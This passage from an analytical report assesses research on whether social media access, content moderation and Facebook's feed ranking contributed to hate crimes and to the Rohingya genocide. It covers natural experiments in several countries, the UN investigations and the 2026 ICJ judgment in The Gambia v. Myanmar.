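Finally, a feed may change what a whole town regards as normal. If everyone sees neighbours calling for a minority's expulsion, people may conclude that such talk is acceptable and join in. An experiment that changes feeds one person at a time would largely miss this, as it would other spillovers between users. Stray and colleagues expect that changing every user's feed would have a larger effect than their experiment did, partly because politicians and journalists would change what they post, but their design could not test this.

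Norms are also difficult to measure. The referee who thought the Bluesky experiment too small also pointed out that when people say how socially appropriate a divisive post is, they may be giving their own opinion or guessing at other people's. To show that a feed had misled people about what others thought, researchers would need to know what others did think, and the feed might have changed that too.

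These possibilities explain how experiments could miss a harmful effect, but they are not evidence that one exists. Experiments could miss a beneficial effect for the same reasons. A ranking might calm a few potential attackers, people might tire of propaganda after years of exposure, and open calls for expulsion might provoke neighbours to condemn them. The Bosnian researchers had good reasons for their prediction but found the opposite. Anyone who argues that a feed radicalised a few dangerous people, or slowly changed what a whole town would tolerate, needs evidence about those people or that town, such as what the attackers saw beforehand or whether violence rose more in places where exposure rose.

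## Natural experiments linking media to ethnic violence

Economists have counted attacks in places where exposure to social media rose or fell for reasons unrelated to ethnic hatred. Unlike the experiments on feeds, these studies measure violence itself. Most of them compare places with more and less social media, rather than two ways of ranking posts.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

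About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them became common. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents that two German non-profits recorded between January 2015 and early 2017. Two thirds were property damage, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

The researchers tested whether attacks rose most in towns with many far-right Facebook users, in the weeks when those users talked most about refugees. They measured weekly discussion by counting posts containing the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of the AfD, an anti-immigration party that let anyone post there. They measured far-right Facebook use in each town by the share of its population that had been active on the page, based on 39,632 people whose place of residence was public. The data covered 4,466 municipalities for 111 weeks.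 They controlled for permanent differences between towns and for anything that affected the whole country equally in a given week.

Attacks per refugee rose more in towns with more AfD users when there were more posts about refugees. Between two towns one standard deviation apart in AfD users, the extra rise from a week with few refugee posts to a week with many (one standard deviation below and above the average) equalled about 35% of the average attack rate. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 55%. Adding 22 more control variables cut the estimate by almost a quarter. Posts on the same page about other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks on refugees.

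A shock from outside Facebook could produce the same pattern. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), a critique of an earlier draft, gave the example of the New Year's Eve assaults in Cologne, which may have prompted both the posts and the attacks. Controlling for the week removes only the part of such a shock that affects every town equally. A town with many AfD users may also have more people ready to attack refugees after bad news, however they hear it. Müller and Schwarz controlled for the AfD's vote share, and this barely changed the result. But the people who burn down refugee homes are a tiny and unusual part of any electorate, so vote share may not show how many of them live in a town.

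They addressed this problem by studying outages. They found 313 cases in which a town had severe internet trouble in a particular week, and eight weeks in which Facebook had major failures across Germany. They assumed that an outage affects attacks only by cutting people off from social media. During both kinds of outage, the extra attacks in towns with many AfD users disappeared. Attacks were about 70% lower than average during the internet outages and 40% lower in the weeks of Facebook outages.

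The internet result rests on very few attacks. The data contain 3,335 attacks in 495,726 municipality-weeks, so at the average rate the 313 municipality-weeks with outages would contain about two. Müller and Schwarz drew 313 municipality-weeks at random 500 times, and 97% of these random sets gave a weaker result than the real outages. That is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't rule out that towns prone to long outages differ from other towns. The estimate is also implausibly large. Losing access completely should reduce the link between posts and attacks to zero, but the estimated effect of an outage is more than five times the size needed to do that.

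The Facebook outages affected the whole country, so they involve far more attacks, about 240 in eight average weeks. But eight weeks is a small sample, and some may have been quiet for other reasons. In the main comparison, the confidence interval for the outages' effect on the extra attacks just includes zero, and with more controls it just excludes zero. Müller and Schwarz also count attacks over the whole week of each outage, so a 40% fall would be surprising if Facebook was down for only a few hours. They wrote in their 2019 abstract that outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime, but that phrase is not in their June 2020 abstract.

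Much of the early criticism concerned the use of Nutella's German Facebook page to measure general Facebook use. The 2018 draft counted people active on the page, but the researchers could locate only 21,915 of them, about five per municipality. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that they would have used local figures on Facebook use if any had existed. The 2019 version relied mainly on AfD users and found similar results with the Nutella measure, so this objection is now weaker. The statistician Dean Eckles made a more general criticism, reported in Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018), that every robustness check supported the thesis, when good checks should push an analysis until it fails.

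According to Marginal Revolution, the researchers told the New York Times that the effect accounted for one tenth of all anti-refugee violence, which would be about 330 of the recorded incidents. This attributable fraction is much more informative than the same draft's headline figure, a 50% increase in attacks where Facebook use was one standard deviation higher. The one-tenth estimate may still be too high, because a burst of hateful posts could lead people to carry out an attack this week that they would otherwise have carried out next month. The method would then find an effect even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

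### VKontakte and hate crime in Russia

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) raised that objection to the German study in *Social Media and Xenophobia*. Their design largely avoids it by counting hate crimes over nine years. They studied VKontakte, a Russian network much like Facebook, which had 55 million users in Russia in 2011, compared with Facebook's 6 million.

Pavel Durov launched VKontakte in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first people could join only through a forum for the university's students. Those students brought in friends and relatives back home, so the network spread faster in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years. Bursztyn and colleagues studied 625 cities and used the number of these students from each city as an instrument for its number of VKontakte users in 2011. They controlled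 for how many students each city had sent a few years earlier and later. The design assumes that, given these controls, sending more students in Durov's years affected later hate crime only through VKontakte.

The researchers used records of murders, assaults and threats from 2007 to 2015, collected by SOVA, a Russian non-profit. They found no consistent effect of VKontakte across all cities, although the confidence intervals were too wide to exclude a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before VKontakte existed, as measured by its vote for the nationalist party Rodina in 2003. A 10% increase in VKontakte users raised hate crime by an estimated 21.7% in the city where Rodina had done best, and had close to no effect where it had done worst. Most cities would fall between these two.

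The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that the network helped people who already hated minorities find each other. But ethnic crimes by single attackers also rose, so coordination is probably only part of the explanation.

The researchers also studied attitudes in 2018 by giving 4,447 people a list of statements and asking only how many they agreed with. Half the lists included an extra statement about feeling "annoyance or dislike" towards some ethnicities. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agreed with that statement, without revealing anyone's individual answer. That share was 38%, compared with 33% when people were asked directly. More VKontakte users in a city meant more hidden hostility, but no significant increase in the hostility people admitted to. The feed experiments in America and Bosnia may have missed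 a similar effect, because they asked people directly how they felt about other groups.

However, the size of the effect on attitudes is hard to believe. A 10% increase in users raised the share with hostile views by an estimated 9.5 percentage points. On the scale the researchers used, doubling the number of users would add about 66 points to a share of 38%, bringing it above 100%, so the estimate can hold only for small changes, if at all.

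Such results are a known risk when an instrument predicts exposure only weakly. A standard measure of the instrument's strength was 16 in the main specification, below the recommended threshold of 23. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledged the problem and reported confidence intervals designed to remain valid with weak instruments. They also tested whether VKontakte had merely made hate crimes more visible and so more likely to enter the database. In that case the effect should have grown as the network grew, but if anything it shrank. They found no similar pattern in crimes from 2004 to 2006, before the network had spread, although incomplete records for those years weaken this test.

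VKontakte seems to have kept a mainly chronological feed until about 2016, after the study's hate-crime data end. If so, engagement ranking did not cause any effect the study found. Even if the company began ranking earlier, the study could not isolate the effect of ranking, because it compares cities with more and fewer users, all of whom had the same kind of feed.

### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States

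Anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States roughly doubled around Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz 2022) tested whether the increase was larger where more people used Twitter. The study used another accident of early adoption, which began at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007. Twitter showed tweets on screens in the festival's hallways and let people join by text message, and the number of daily tweets tripled. Eight years later, the home counties of people who joined that month and followed the festival on Twitter still had more Twitter users than otherwise similar counties.

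Counties that send people to a technology festival are unusual, so the researchers also controlled for followers of the festival who had joined Twitter before March 2007. The remaining assumption is that Twitter use was the only difference between the home counties of the March recruits and those of the earlier ones that could have made anti-Muslim crime rise after Trump's campaign began in June 2015. The two sets of counties had very similar populations and economies, and crime had not been rising faster in the March recruits' counties before the campaign.

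A one standard deviation increase in Twitter use led to a 32% larger increase in anti-Muslim hate crime, and all the reported confidence intervals exclude zero. The instrument was much stronger than the one in the Russian study. In placebo tests, it did not predict changes in property crime, and followers of other music festivals did not predict changes in hate crime. The version that Müller and Schwarz published in 2023 has the same main finding.

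The 32% is the increase in a county's average number of such crimes plus one. The researchers added one so that they could take logarithms, which matters because most counties recorded few or no such crimes. In a county that averaged one crime a year, a 32% increase takes the total from 2 to 2.64, so crimes rise from 1 to 1.64, or by 64%. In a county with no crimes, they rise from 0 to 0.32. A different statistical model that does not require adding one gave similar results.

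The most serious remaining problem is how hate crimes are reported. Local police decide which crimes to pass on to the FBI as hate crimes, and victims or officers in counties with many Twitter users may have become more alert to anti-Muslim motives after 2015. Müller and Schwarz cite a national survey in which victims became, if anything, slightly less likely to go to the police. That is reassuring nationally, but it can't show whether reporting changed differently in counties with more Twitter users. Only 155 counties gained festival followers in March 2007, so a change in reporting in a few dozen of them could affect the result.

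As in Russia, the effect depended on existing hostility. Higher Twitter use was associated with more anti-Muslim crime only in counties where the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, had identified at least one hate group. But in the United States the effect came entirely from crimes by single perpetrators. One would expect the opposite if Twitter mainly helped people to organise.

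The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of Trump's own tweets. In 2017 he tweeted about Muslims roughly twice as often on days when he played golf, although he sent about the same number of tweets overall. Using golf days as an instrument, they found that his tweets about Muslims predicted more hate crime on the following days, as well as more coverage of Muslims on cable news. They call this analysis suggestive. It covers only one year and one very famous person, whose messages also reached people through television.

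The association between Twitter use and anti-Muslim crime began when Twitter's feed was still mostly chronological. The gap in anti-Muslim crime between counties with high and low Twitter use had already opened in 2015, and Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in early 2016. Before that, the only exception to chronological order was a short recap of missed tweets, added in 2015. Ranking may have widened the gap from 2016 onwards, but the presidential primaries began in the same weeks, so a comparison of the years before and after could not easily separate their effects.

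### Germany's law on removing hateful posts

In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly. The fines took effect in January 2018. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, used the law to study whether removing hateful posts reduces violence.

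The law changed what people could read. The researchers scored tweets about refugees with software that estimates how offensive readers would find a message. The average score fell by 19% among the users who had previously been most toxic and by 5% among AfD followers. Part of the fall came from Twitter deleting posts, and part probably came from people writing milder ones.

Attacks on refugees then fell more in towns where more people followed the AfD on Facebook, by 1% for each standard deviation in followers per head. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that, without the law, attacks would have followed the same trend in towns with many AfD followers as in towns with few. But attacks had peaked in early 2016 and were already falling. If they had risen most in towns with many AfD followers, they might have fallen most there even without the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues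 found similar trends in both kinds of town just before the law took effect, and their result held after many adjustments, including for the number of refugees already living in each town. These checks weaken the objection, but a slight difference in trends could still produce an effect as small as 1%.

The researchers also compared Germany with a weighted average of 21 other countries, chosen to match Germany's earlier record of hate crime. By this comparison, the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year, far more than their other estimate implies. German non-profits recorded about 2,000 anti-refugee incidents a year in this period. If the effect is proportional to the number of AfD followers, and the average town has about one standard deviation's worth, as in the earlier German data, the other estimate implies that the law prevented roughly 20 incidents a year. The figure of 250 includes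 crimes against other groups, which may explain part of the difference. But because that figure depends on a single country, anything else that happened only in Germany from 2018 would also affect it.

The law's effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. A survey that followed the same Germans over time found that social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve. The researchers infer that removing posts made attacks harder to organise. If they are right, a platform can affect violence without changing how the average user feels about a minority, and the null results of the feed experiments are weaker evidence that platforms are safe than they first appear.

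### Phones and Facebook in poorer countries

The police in Germany, Russia and the United States at least nominally protect minorities, and none of these countries was fighting a civil war at home on the scale of Myanmar's ethnic conflicts. Evidence from places with such conflicts is less consistent.

Bailard (2015) found that mobile phones changed the probability that ethnic groups would come into conflict with their governments, depending on each group's size, political status and geographic concentration. These results suggest that phones make it easier to organise and share grievances. However, they concern fighting between groups and the state, and phones carry calls and texts as well as social media. Atherton's *Can The Expansion Of Cell Phone Coverage Lead To Violent Conflict?* reports that the political scientist Chris Clary objected to similar research because phones help people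 report violence, so places with better coverage may only appear more violent.

Myanmar provides a natural test because cheap phones with internet access spread there very quickly after 2012. Bergren (2017) found no increase in ethnic violence as phone coverage grew. More often, violence fell as coverage grew, suggesting that phones may have had a calming effect on certain ethnic groups. But Bergren mainly examined whether minorities would use phones to organise rebellion against the state, so the findings may not apply to attacks on a minority by the army and its supporters.

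*When Facebook Is the Internet* (Tähtinen 2021; published in *World Development* in 2024) uses phone coverage in Myanmar to indicate where Facebook was available, because most people there went online by phone, mainly through the Facebook app. Access was not associated with more frequent or more intense ethnic conflict, except around the Rohingya crisis, when there was suggestive evidence of a link.

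The exception is the case that matters most here, but it calls for caution. A researcher who looks at several conflicts is likely to find a relationship in one of them by chance. Coverage in northern Rakhine may also have been related to roads, towns and army bases, which would have affected where soldiers went. The null result for the rest of the country is not very surprising, because most of Myanmar's conflicts are long wars between the army and armed groups, which hateful posts about Muslims would hardly influence. The study gives some support to the access claim for the Rohingya but none for ethnic conflict in general.

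### Radio, which has no recommender

Some of the best-known evidence that media can cause mass killing comes from Rwanda, where Hutu extremists murdered at least half a million Tutsi between April and July 1994. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. Bursztyn and colleagues note that speeches by senior officials, including the prime minister, were an integral part of the station's propaganda.

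In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment, because they blocked the signal of the radio station RTLM in some villages but not in others at a similar distance from the transmitters. He assumed that, after controlling for distance, altitude and similar features, the hills affected violence only through the radio. He measured participation by the number of people in each village whom local courts later prosecuted for the genocide, and estimated that RTLM accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total. More of the station's effect on militia violence in a village came from reception in neighbouring villages than from reception in the village itself.

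Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed convicted perpetrators, had already questioned the popular view that radio drove the country to murder. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he argued that RTLM's range was limited, that the pattern of broadcasts did not closely match the pattern of killing, and that most of the men joined in after others recruited them face to face. He concluded that radio had some effect, mainly on hardliners and in combination with other forces. This can be reconciled with the later estimate, since a station responsible for 10% of participants would have had no part in recruiting the other 90%.

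In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) challenged the estimate. The study behind it measures where people could have received RTLM, which is a poor guide to who owned a radio, listened to the station and acted on what they heard. If few people in the hills listened, some other difference between the villages may have produced the result. Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of killing, because they depend on witnesses who survived and were willing to accuse their neighbours.

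*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) reports that many Croats near the border listened to Serbian public radio, mostly for its non-political programmes. Croatian villages that could receive the signal gave more votes to extreme nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti than similar villages that could not. The station's nationalist content, though intended for Serbs, had apparently made Croats more hostile to them. A laboratory experiment also found that hearing the radio increased anti-Serb feeling. The research took place a decade after the war and did not measure violence, so it is evidence about hostility more than about attacks.

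Radio sends everyone the same programmes in the same order. If the Rwandan and Croatian findings are right, hateful material can increase hostility, and even participation in genocide, without software that selects it for each listener. Ranking might still have a similar effect if it filled a person's feed with incitement, as an editor at RTLM chose to fill the station's schedule. But the radio studies are another reason not to treat evidence that hatred on Facebook led to violence as evidence about the effect of its ranking.

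### Access, moderation and ranking

The studies differ in what they compare, and this determines which of the four claims they can support:

| Setting | What differed | Main result | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2015–2017 | Local use of Facebook, and outages | Facebook accounted for about a tenth of attacks | Access |
| Russia, 2007–2015 | Number of VKontakte users | More hate crime, only in nationalist cities | Access |
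| United States, 2010–2017 | Number of Twitter users | 32% larger rise per standard deviation | Access |
| Germany, from 2018 | Removal of hateful posts | 1% fewer attacks per standard deviation | Moderation |
| Myanmar | Phone coverage | No effect, except perhaps on the Rohingya crisis | Access |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Radio signal | About 10% of perpetrators | None of the four |
| Croatia | Radio signal | More nationalist votes and graffiti | None of the four |

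The access claim has the most support. Three studies of different platforms, each using a different natural experiment, found that social media increased hate crime in at least some places. Each study has serious weaknesses, but a single flaw is unlikely to explain all three results. However, the studies share some researchers, and journals are more likely to publish positive findings than null ones. The evidence from countries in the middle of ethnic wars is mostly null. One direct study supports the moderation claim, and the effect it found was small.

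None of the studies compares engagement ranking with another way of ordering the feed. Those that use outages or differences in the number of users compare levels of access to the whole platform, and the NetzDG made companies delete posts without changing how they ranked the rest.

The access estimates can still give a rough idea of how much ranking might matter. Suppose that Facebook caused a tenth of the attacks in Germany, and that this effect was proportional to the number of hostile posts people saw. Suppose also that ranking increased exposure to such posts by 39%, the figure for toxic posts on X in 2024. Then 0.39/1.39, or about 28%, of the exposure came from ranking, and ranking accounted for just under 3% of the attacks. The calculation combines an early German estimate with an audit of a different platform nearly a decade later, and the true figure could easily be zero or several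 times as high. But it shows how access to Facebook could have a substantial effect even if ranking did not.

Even if no platform introduced ranking in some regions before others, researchers could study one that changed its feed everywhere at once and test whether violence then rose most where it had the most users. Twitter changed its feed in 2016, an election year in the United States, which makes such a study harder there, but the change also reached many countries that were not holding elections.

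### From hate crimes to mass killing

The findings on hate crime are limited evidence about the army's campaign in Rakhine in 2017, because the soldiers who burned villages acted on orders and with the state behind them, while a German who sets fire to a refugee home acts without orders and risks prison. The evidence from Russia and from the German law suggested that social media contributes to hate crime partly by helping violent people find each other and act together. An army can already coordinate through its barracks, radios and chain of command. Coordination through Facebook could have mattered more for the civilians who joined in, although UN investigators thought the army had organised them too.

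The comparisons would also miss any effect on a country's leaders. If years of hateful posts persuade a government that the public will welcome an expulsion, the decision affects every town, including those without Facebook, so comparing towns with more and fewer users would show no difference. The Rwandan estimate has the same limit. It measures how many more people joined in where they could hear RTLM, once the genocide was under way, and cannot show whether the station made the genocide more likely to happen.

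The average estimates could be too low for places like Rakhine, because in both Russia and the United States social media increased hate crime only where hostility to minorities was already strong or organised. Hostility to the Rohingya was both. But where hostility is so extreme that the state has already taken away a minority's citizenship and restricted its movement, more propaganda may make little difference to what people are prepared to do.

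Rwanda is the closest comparison because officials organised the genocide and huge numbers of civilians took part in the killing. But the estimate there is the share of perpetrators who joined because of the radio, not the share of deaths it caused. The share of deaths could be lower, because those perpetrators may have killed fewer people than militia leaders did, or higher, because they may have revealed where families were hiding. These studies make it plausible that hateful media increased civilian participation in violence by roughly a tenth. They provide no comparable estimate for killing by soldiers under orders.

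## What UN investigators and the World Court established about Myanmar

Comparing towns reveals little about a campaign that generals planned and soldiers carried out under orders. Three bodies have investigated that campaign directly: a UN fact-finding mission, a UN body that prepares evidence for trials, and the International Court of Justice (the World Court), which settles disputes between states. They have established a good deal about who spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, but much less about what that hatred led people to do.

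### The Fact-Finding Mission

The UN Human Rights Council set up the mission in March 2017, five months before the mass expulsions. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, made his "determining role" remark to reporters on 12 March 2018, months before the mission published its findings. He explained that social media had contributed substantially to acrimony and conflict among the public. As Reuters reported it, he did not say that Facebook had led the army to act, or discuss how the platform ordered posts.

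The mission's members worded their written report of August 2018 more carefully, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". They also called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, which suggests they did not think they had settled that question.

The UN investigators went a little further in a 440-page version that followed in September, writing that they had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had raised tension and created a climate in which people might be more receptive to calls for violence. This is a causal claim, but it concerns attitudes rather than any particular attack. The investigators had found more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hatred of Muslims or of the Rohingya, and had held 875 in-depth interviews, mostly with victims and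 eyewitnesses. Such interviews can establish what soldiers did in a village, but they can't reliably show whether a neighbour who joined in would have stayed at home if he had seen different posts.

The investigators learned most about moderation, partly through their own experience. They used Facebook's normal reporting system four times to report a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with them. Users had shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some comments called for the man's death. Facebook replied each time that the post did not break its rules. The post came down several weeks later, after the investigators turned to a contact at the company. Months after that, they found at least 16 copies still in circulation. This is only one post, but most people in Myanmar who complained had less influence than a UN investigation and no contact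 at the company. The episode supports the moderation claim and helps explain why the mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective".

The mission's written reports contain no conclusion that Facebook played a determining role in the genocide. Later writers have often attributed that conclusion to the mission by conflating the spoken and written statements.

### How investigators identified the military network

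When the mission finished its work in 2019, it gave its evidence to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN had created to build case files for prosecutors. In 2024 the IIMM published an analysis of anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. It counted 10,485 hateful items on 43 pages from July to December 2017, an average of about 57 a day in total, or slightly more than one a day per page.

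The people who ran these pages hid their connection with the armed forces, so the analysts had to work out who they were. The analysts found that seemingly unrelated pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and that the same material appeared on several of them almost simultaneously.

The analysis is strong evidence that the military ran a covert propaganda campaign against the Rohingya on Facebook. Some of these signs could have innocent explanations on their own. Mobile phone companies often give many customers the same internet address, so two strangers can appear to be posting from one place. Two nationalist pages might publish the same picture within minutes because both copied it from a third. Shared administrators are harder to explain innocently, because someone who already controls a page has to grant that role. When pages share administrators and addresses and also publish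 the same material at the same time, coincidence is very unlikely.

The figure of 10,485 is much weaker evidence about the campaign's effects, because it counts what the network published and not how many people saw it. It also combines six months in which posts could have had different effects. Posts from July could have prepared people for violence. By December most of the refugees had already fled, and a new post could do little more than make the public more willing to accept what the army had done.

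The network also did not need engagement ranking to reach people. A newest-first feed favours bursts of posts, and near-simultaneous posting is an extreme case of this. A user who followed five of the pages and logged in soon after they posted the same rumour could have seen it five times in a row.

### The judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia, a West African country, took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice in November 2019 on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, according to IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. It accused Myanmar of breaking the 1948 Genocide Convention, which defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) explained after the January 2026 hearings that the case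 concerned the state's responsibility, not the criminal guilt of individuals.

The court gave its judgment on 19 November 2026. It runs to 191 pages and is the first in which the court has held a state responsible for genocide, AFP's *Five key points from historic ICJ Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026) reported. An unofficial guide, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, lists the votes of the 15 judges:

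| Did Myanmar... | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| commit genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| fail to prevent genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| fail to punish those responsible? | Yes | 11–4 |
| fail to pass the laws the convention requires? | Yes | 14–1 |
| directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | No | 14–1 |

The judges required evidence of genocide to be "fully conclusive", which the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The Fact-Finding Mission had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings, so the judges used them with some caution, although they thought its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to the IIMM's work, which followed a stricter standard.

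Facebook is a small part of the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). According to its contents list, the judgment has 16 paragraphs of factual findings about hate speech. Five of them concern the armed forces and Min Aung Hlaing, their commander-in-chief in 2017, and eight (paragraphs 161–168) concern a "Facebook military network". The clearance operations take up 104 paragraphs. Length is only a rough guide to importance, but the case against Myanmar clearly rested mainly on what its forces did in the villages.

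*The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2026) reports that The Gambia relied on the IIMM's analysis to support its allegation that the military deliberately spread hate speech on Facebook. That analysis was one of nine reports that the IIMM shared with both sides. The judges gave considerable weight to six reports, but the IIMM does not list which six.

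Some of the propaganda was public. The Fact-Finding Mission had already quoted a public statement by the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, at the height of the operations, that the "Bengali problem" was "an unfinished job". "Bengali" is a name for the Rohingya that implies they are foreigners. He did not need secret pages to make his views known, but the pages could make it look as if ordinary people had come to the same views independently.

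### Hate speech as evidence of intent

The judges returned to hate speech in paragraphs 402–404, when they considered whether Myanmar had intended to destroy the Rohingya. Courts rarely have direct evidence of a government's intent, so they infer it from conduct and circumstances. The judgment lists ten factors relevant to this inference, including anti-Rohingya hate speech, which the judges treated as part of the general context, together with discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and forced displacement. The other factors include sexual violence, the targeting of children and the scale of the operations.

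Hate speech can be good evidence of intent without having caused anything, just as a diary can prove that a murderer planned a killing he would have committed anyway. The military network's posts could show what the military wanted even if no soldier or civilian acted differently after reading them. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) summarised the court as holding that decades of discrimination and hate speech "contributed to" genocidal acts. That is a causal claim, but these three paragraphs come from the part of the judgment about inferring intent. They do not measure how much violence the speech produced, let alone how much the Facebook posts did.

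Six judges wrote in a joint dissent that they had no doubt Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but were not convinced that the forces had meant to destroy the Rohingya. They thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the operations. According to Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, both sides accepted that an intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but that it need not be the only intent. An army may want both to drive people out and to destroy them as a group. The judges disagreed about whether the first aim alone could reasonably explain the evidence.

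The Facebook posts probably do little to settle that disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dehumanising propaganda accompanies 90% of campaigns to destroy a group, 75% of campaigns to expel one and 15% of genuine counter-insurgency operations. Finding such propaganda would then multiply the odds of destruction over counter-insurgency by 6 (0.90/0.15), but the odds of destruction over expulsion by only 1.2 (0.90/0.75). The posts therefore weaken Myanmar's argument that it was fighting terrorists much more than they weaken the dissenters' explanations. To reject those explanations, the majority needed other evidence, such as the killing of people who could have been driven away.

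The majority were "fully convinced" of the intent to destroy, and found many features of the operations inconsistent with counter-insurgency. But the dissenters' doubt is serious, and some outside lawyers share part of it. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Myanmar's government rejected the ruling as unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

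This split matters less to the question of what Facebook caused than it might seem from the vote. An army that sets out to expel or punish a whole population acts as deliberately as one that sets out to destroy it. On any of these accounts, the violence was mainly a state campaign, not a riot that grew out of online rumours. Milanovic adds that most of the people whose deaths were at issue were already in the military's power when its forces killed them.

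### The rejected claim of incitement

The Gambia also argued that Myanmar had incited genocide, which is a separate breach of the convention. One of its lawyers, Jessica Jones, told the court in January 2026 that members of the military had called the Rohingya "Muslim dogs" and said they should be made "extinct". She also described a video, posted on Facebook in August 2017, in which a soldier gave "clear encouragement of genocidal violence" (Johnson, 2026, *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears*). The court rejected the incitement claim by 14 votes to one, and those 14 included at least five of the six judges who dissented on genocide.

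Incitement is a narrower legal idea than harm, so the judges could reject the claim without finding that the propaganda was harmless. Because the convention prohibits incitement whether or not anyone acts on it, The Gambia did not have to prove that a post had led to a killing, and the judges did not have to rule that out.

The incitement must also be direct. The UN tribunal for Rwanda distinguished direct incitement from hate speech in general. The speaker has to call on the audience to commit genocide, in terms the audience will understand, and has to intend that result. A page that compares the Rohingya to dogs every day for a year might make its readers much more willing to attack them without meeting that definition. Incitement does not have to succeed, so a general who openly called for a massacre would meet the definition even if everyone ignored him.

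The finding is also limited to the incitement of private persons. It does not establish how the propaganda affected soldiers and police officers, who carried out most of the violence.

The court held Myanmar responsible for failing to prevent genocide because it did nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks alongside its forces. These civilians are the people Facebook posts could most plausibly have moved to violence. But a villager who sees soldiers burning his neighbours' houses, and sees that nobody will stop him from looting them, already has an opportunity and a sign of official approval. To find out what Facebook added, an investigator would have to establish what the participants had read and compare the participants with similar men who stayed at home.

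That would be difficult even with Myanmar's full cooperation, which it did not give. In 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence related to the alleged genocide, and in 2026 it ruled that Myanmar had violated that order. Some military records that could show how officers used Facebook, and what they thought they were achieving with it, may no longer exist.

### Why no official finding covers ranking

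None of the three bodies set out to compare Facebook's ranking with another way of ordering posts. The Fact-Finding Mission was investigating human rights abuses, and its criticism of Facebook was mainly about moderation. Amnesty International, whose own case against Meta centers on the company's algorithms, notes that the mission did not overtly examine them. The IIMM's analysts studied what the pages published and who controlled them. The court had to decide whether Myanmar had met its obligations under a treaty. That did not require it to consider what feed users would otherwise have seen, and no heading in its judgment concerns Meta's software.

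The gap also has a legal explanation. Opinio Juris' *How Myanmar's Incitement Landscape Can Inform Platform Regulation* (2020) points out that international law has formal procedures for holding states and individuals responsible for incitement to genocide, but none for companies. Only states can be parties to a case at the World Court, so Facebook could appear there only as the place where Myanmar's forces had published something. Rohingya refugees have sued Meta in the United States, but a private lawsuit is not an official inquiry into how the platform worked.

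Lawyers in the genocide case wanted Facebook's data. In a 2021 ruling reported by Dawn, the American judge Zia Faruqui ordered the company to release posts it had removed for their role in inciting violence against the Rohingya. Facebook had resisted on the basis of US privacy law. Faruqui wrote that withholding the posts would waste a chance to understand "how disinformation begat genocide", a phrase that presupposes disinformation led to the genocide. The deleted posts can show what the military wanted people to believe, which was what The Gambia needed, but they can't show anything about ranking without viewing records.

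The official findings about the military network weaken the case that Facebook's ranking was to blame for the supply of hateful posts. The network had a political reason to publish hatred, and would probably have continued under any ranking that let people see it. In Europe, by contrast, political parties told Facebook that they had become more negative because the ranking rewarded it. If most hatred in Myanmar had come from publishers seeking reach in this way, a different ranking might have led them to write something else.

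The military's involvement makes the ranking more worrying in one respect, because a network with 43 pages and a steady supply of material can try many versions of a rumour and repeat the ones that spread. If engagement ranking did favour hostile posts in Burmese, the military would have been better placed to exploit it than an ordinary nationalist with one account. Deliberate propaganda and amplification by software are therefore compatible explanations, and evidence of the propaganda doesn't establish how much the software amplified it.

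## How far Facebook's ranking contributed in Myanmar

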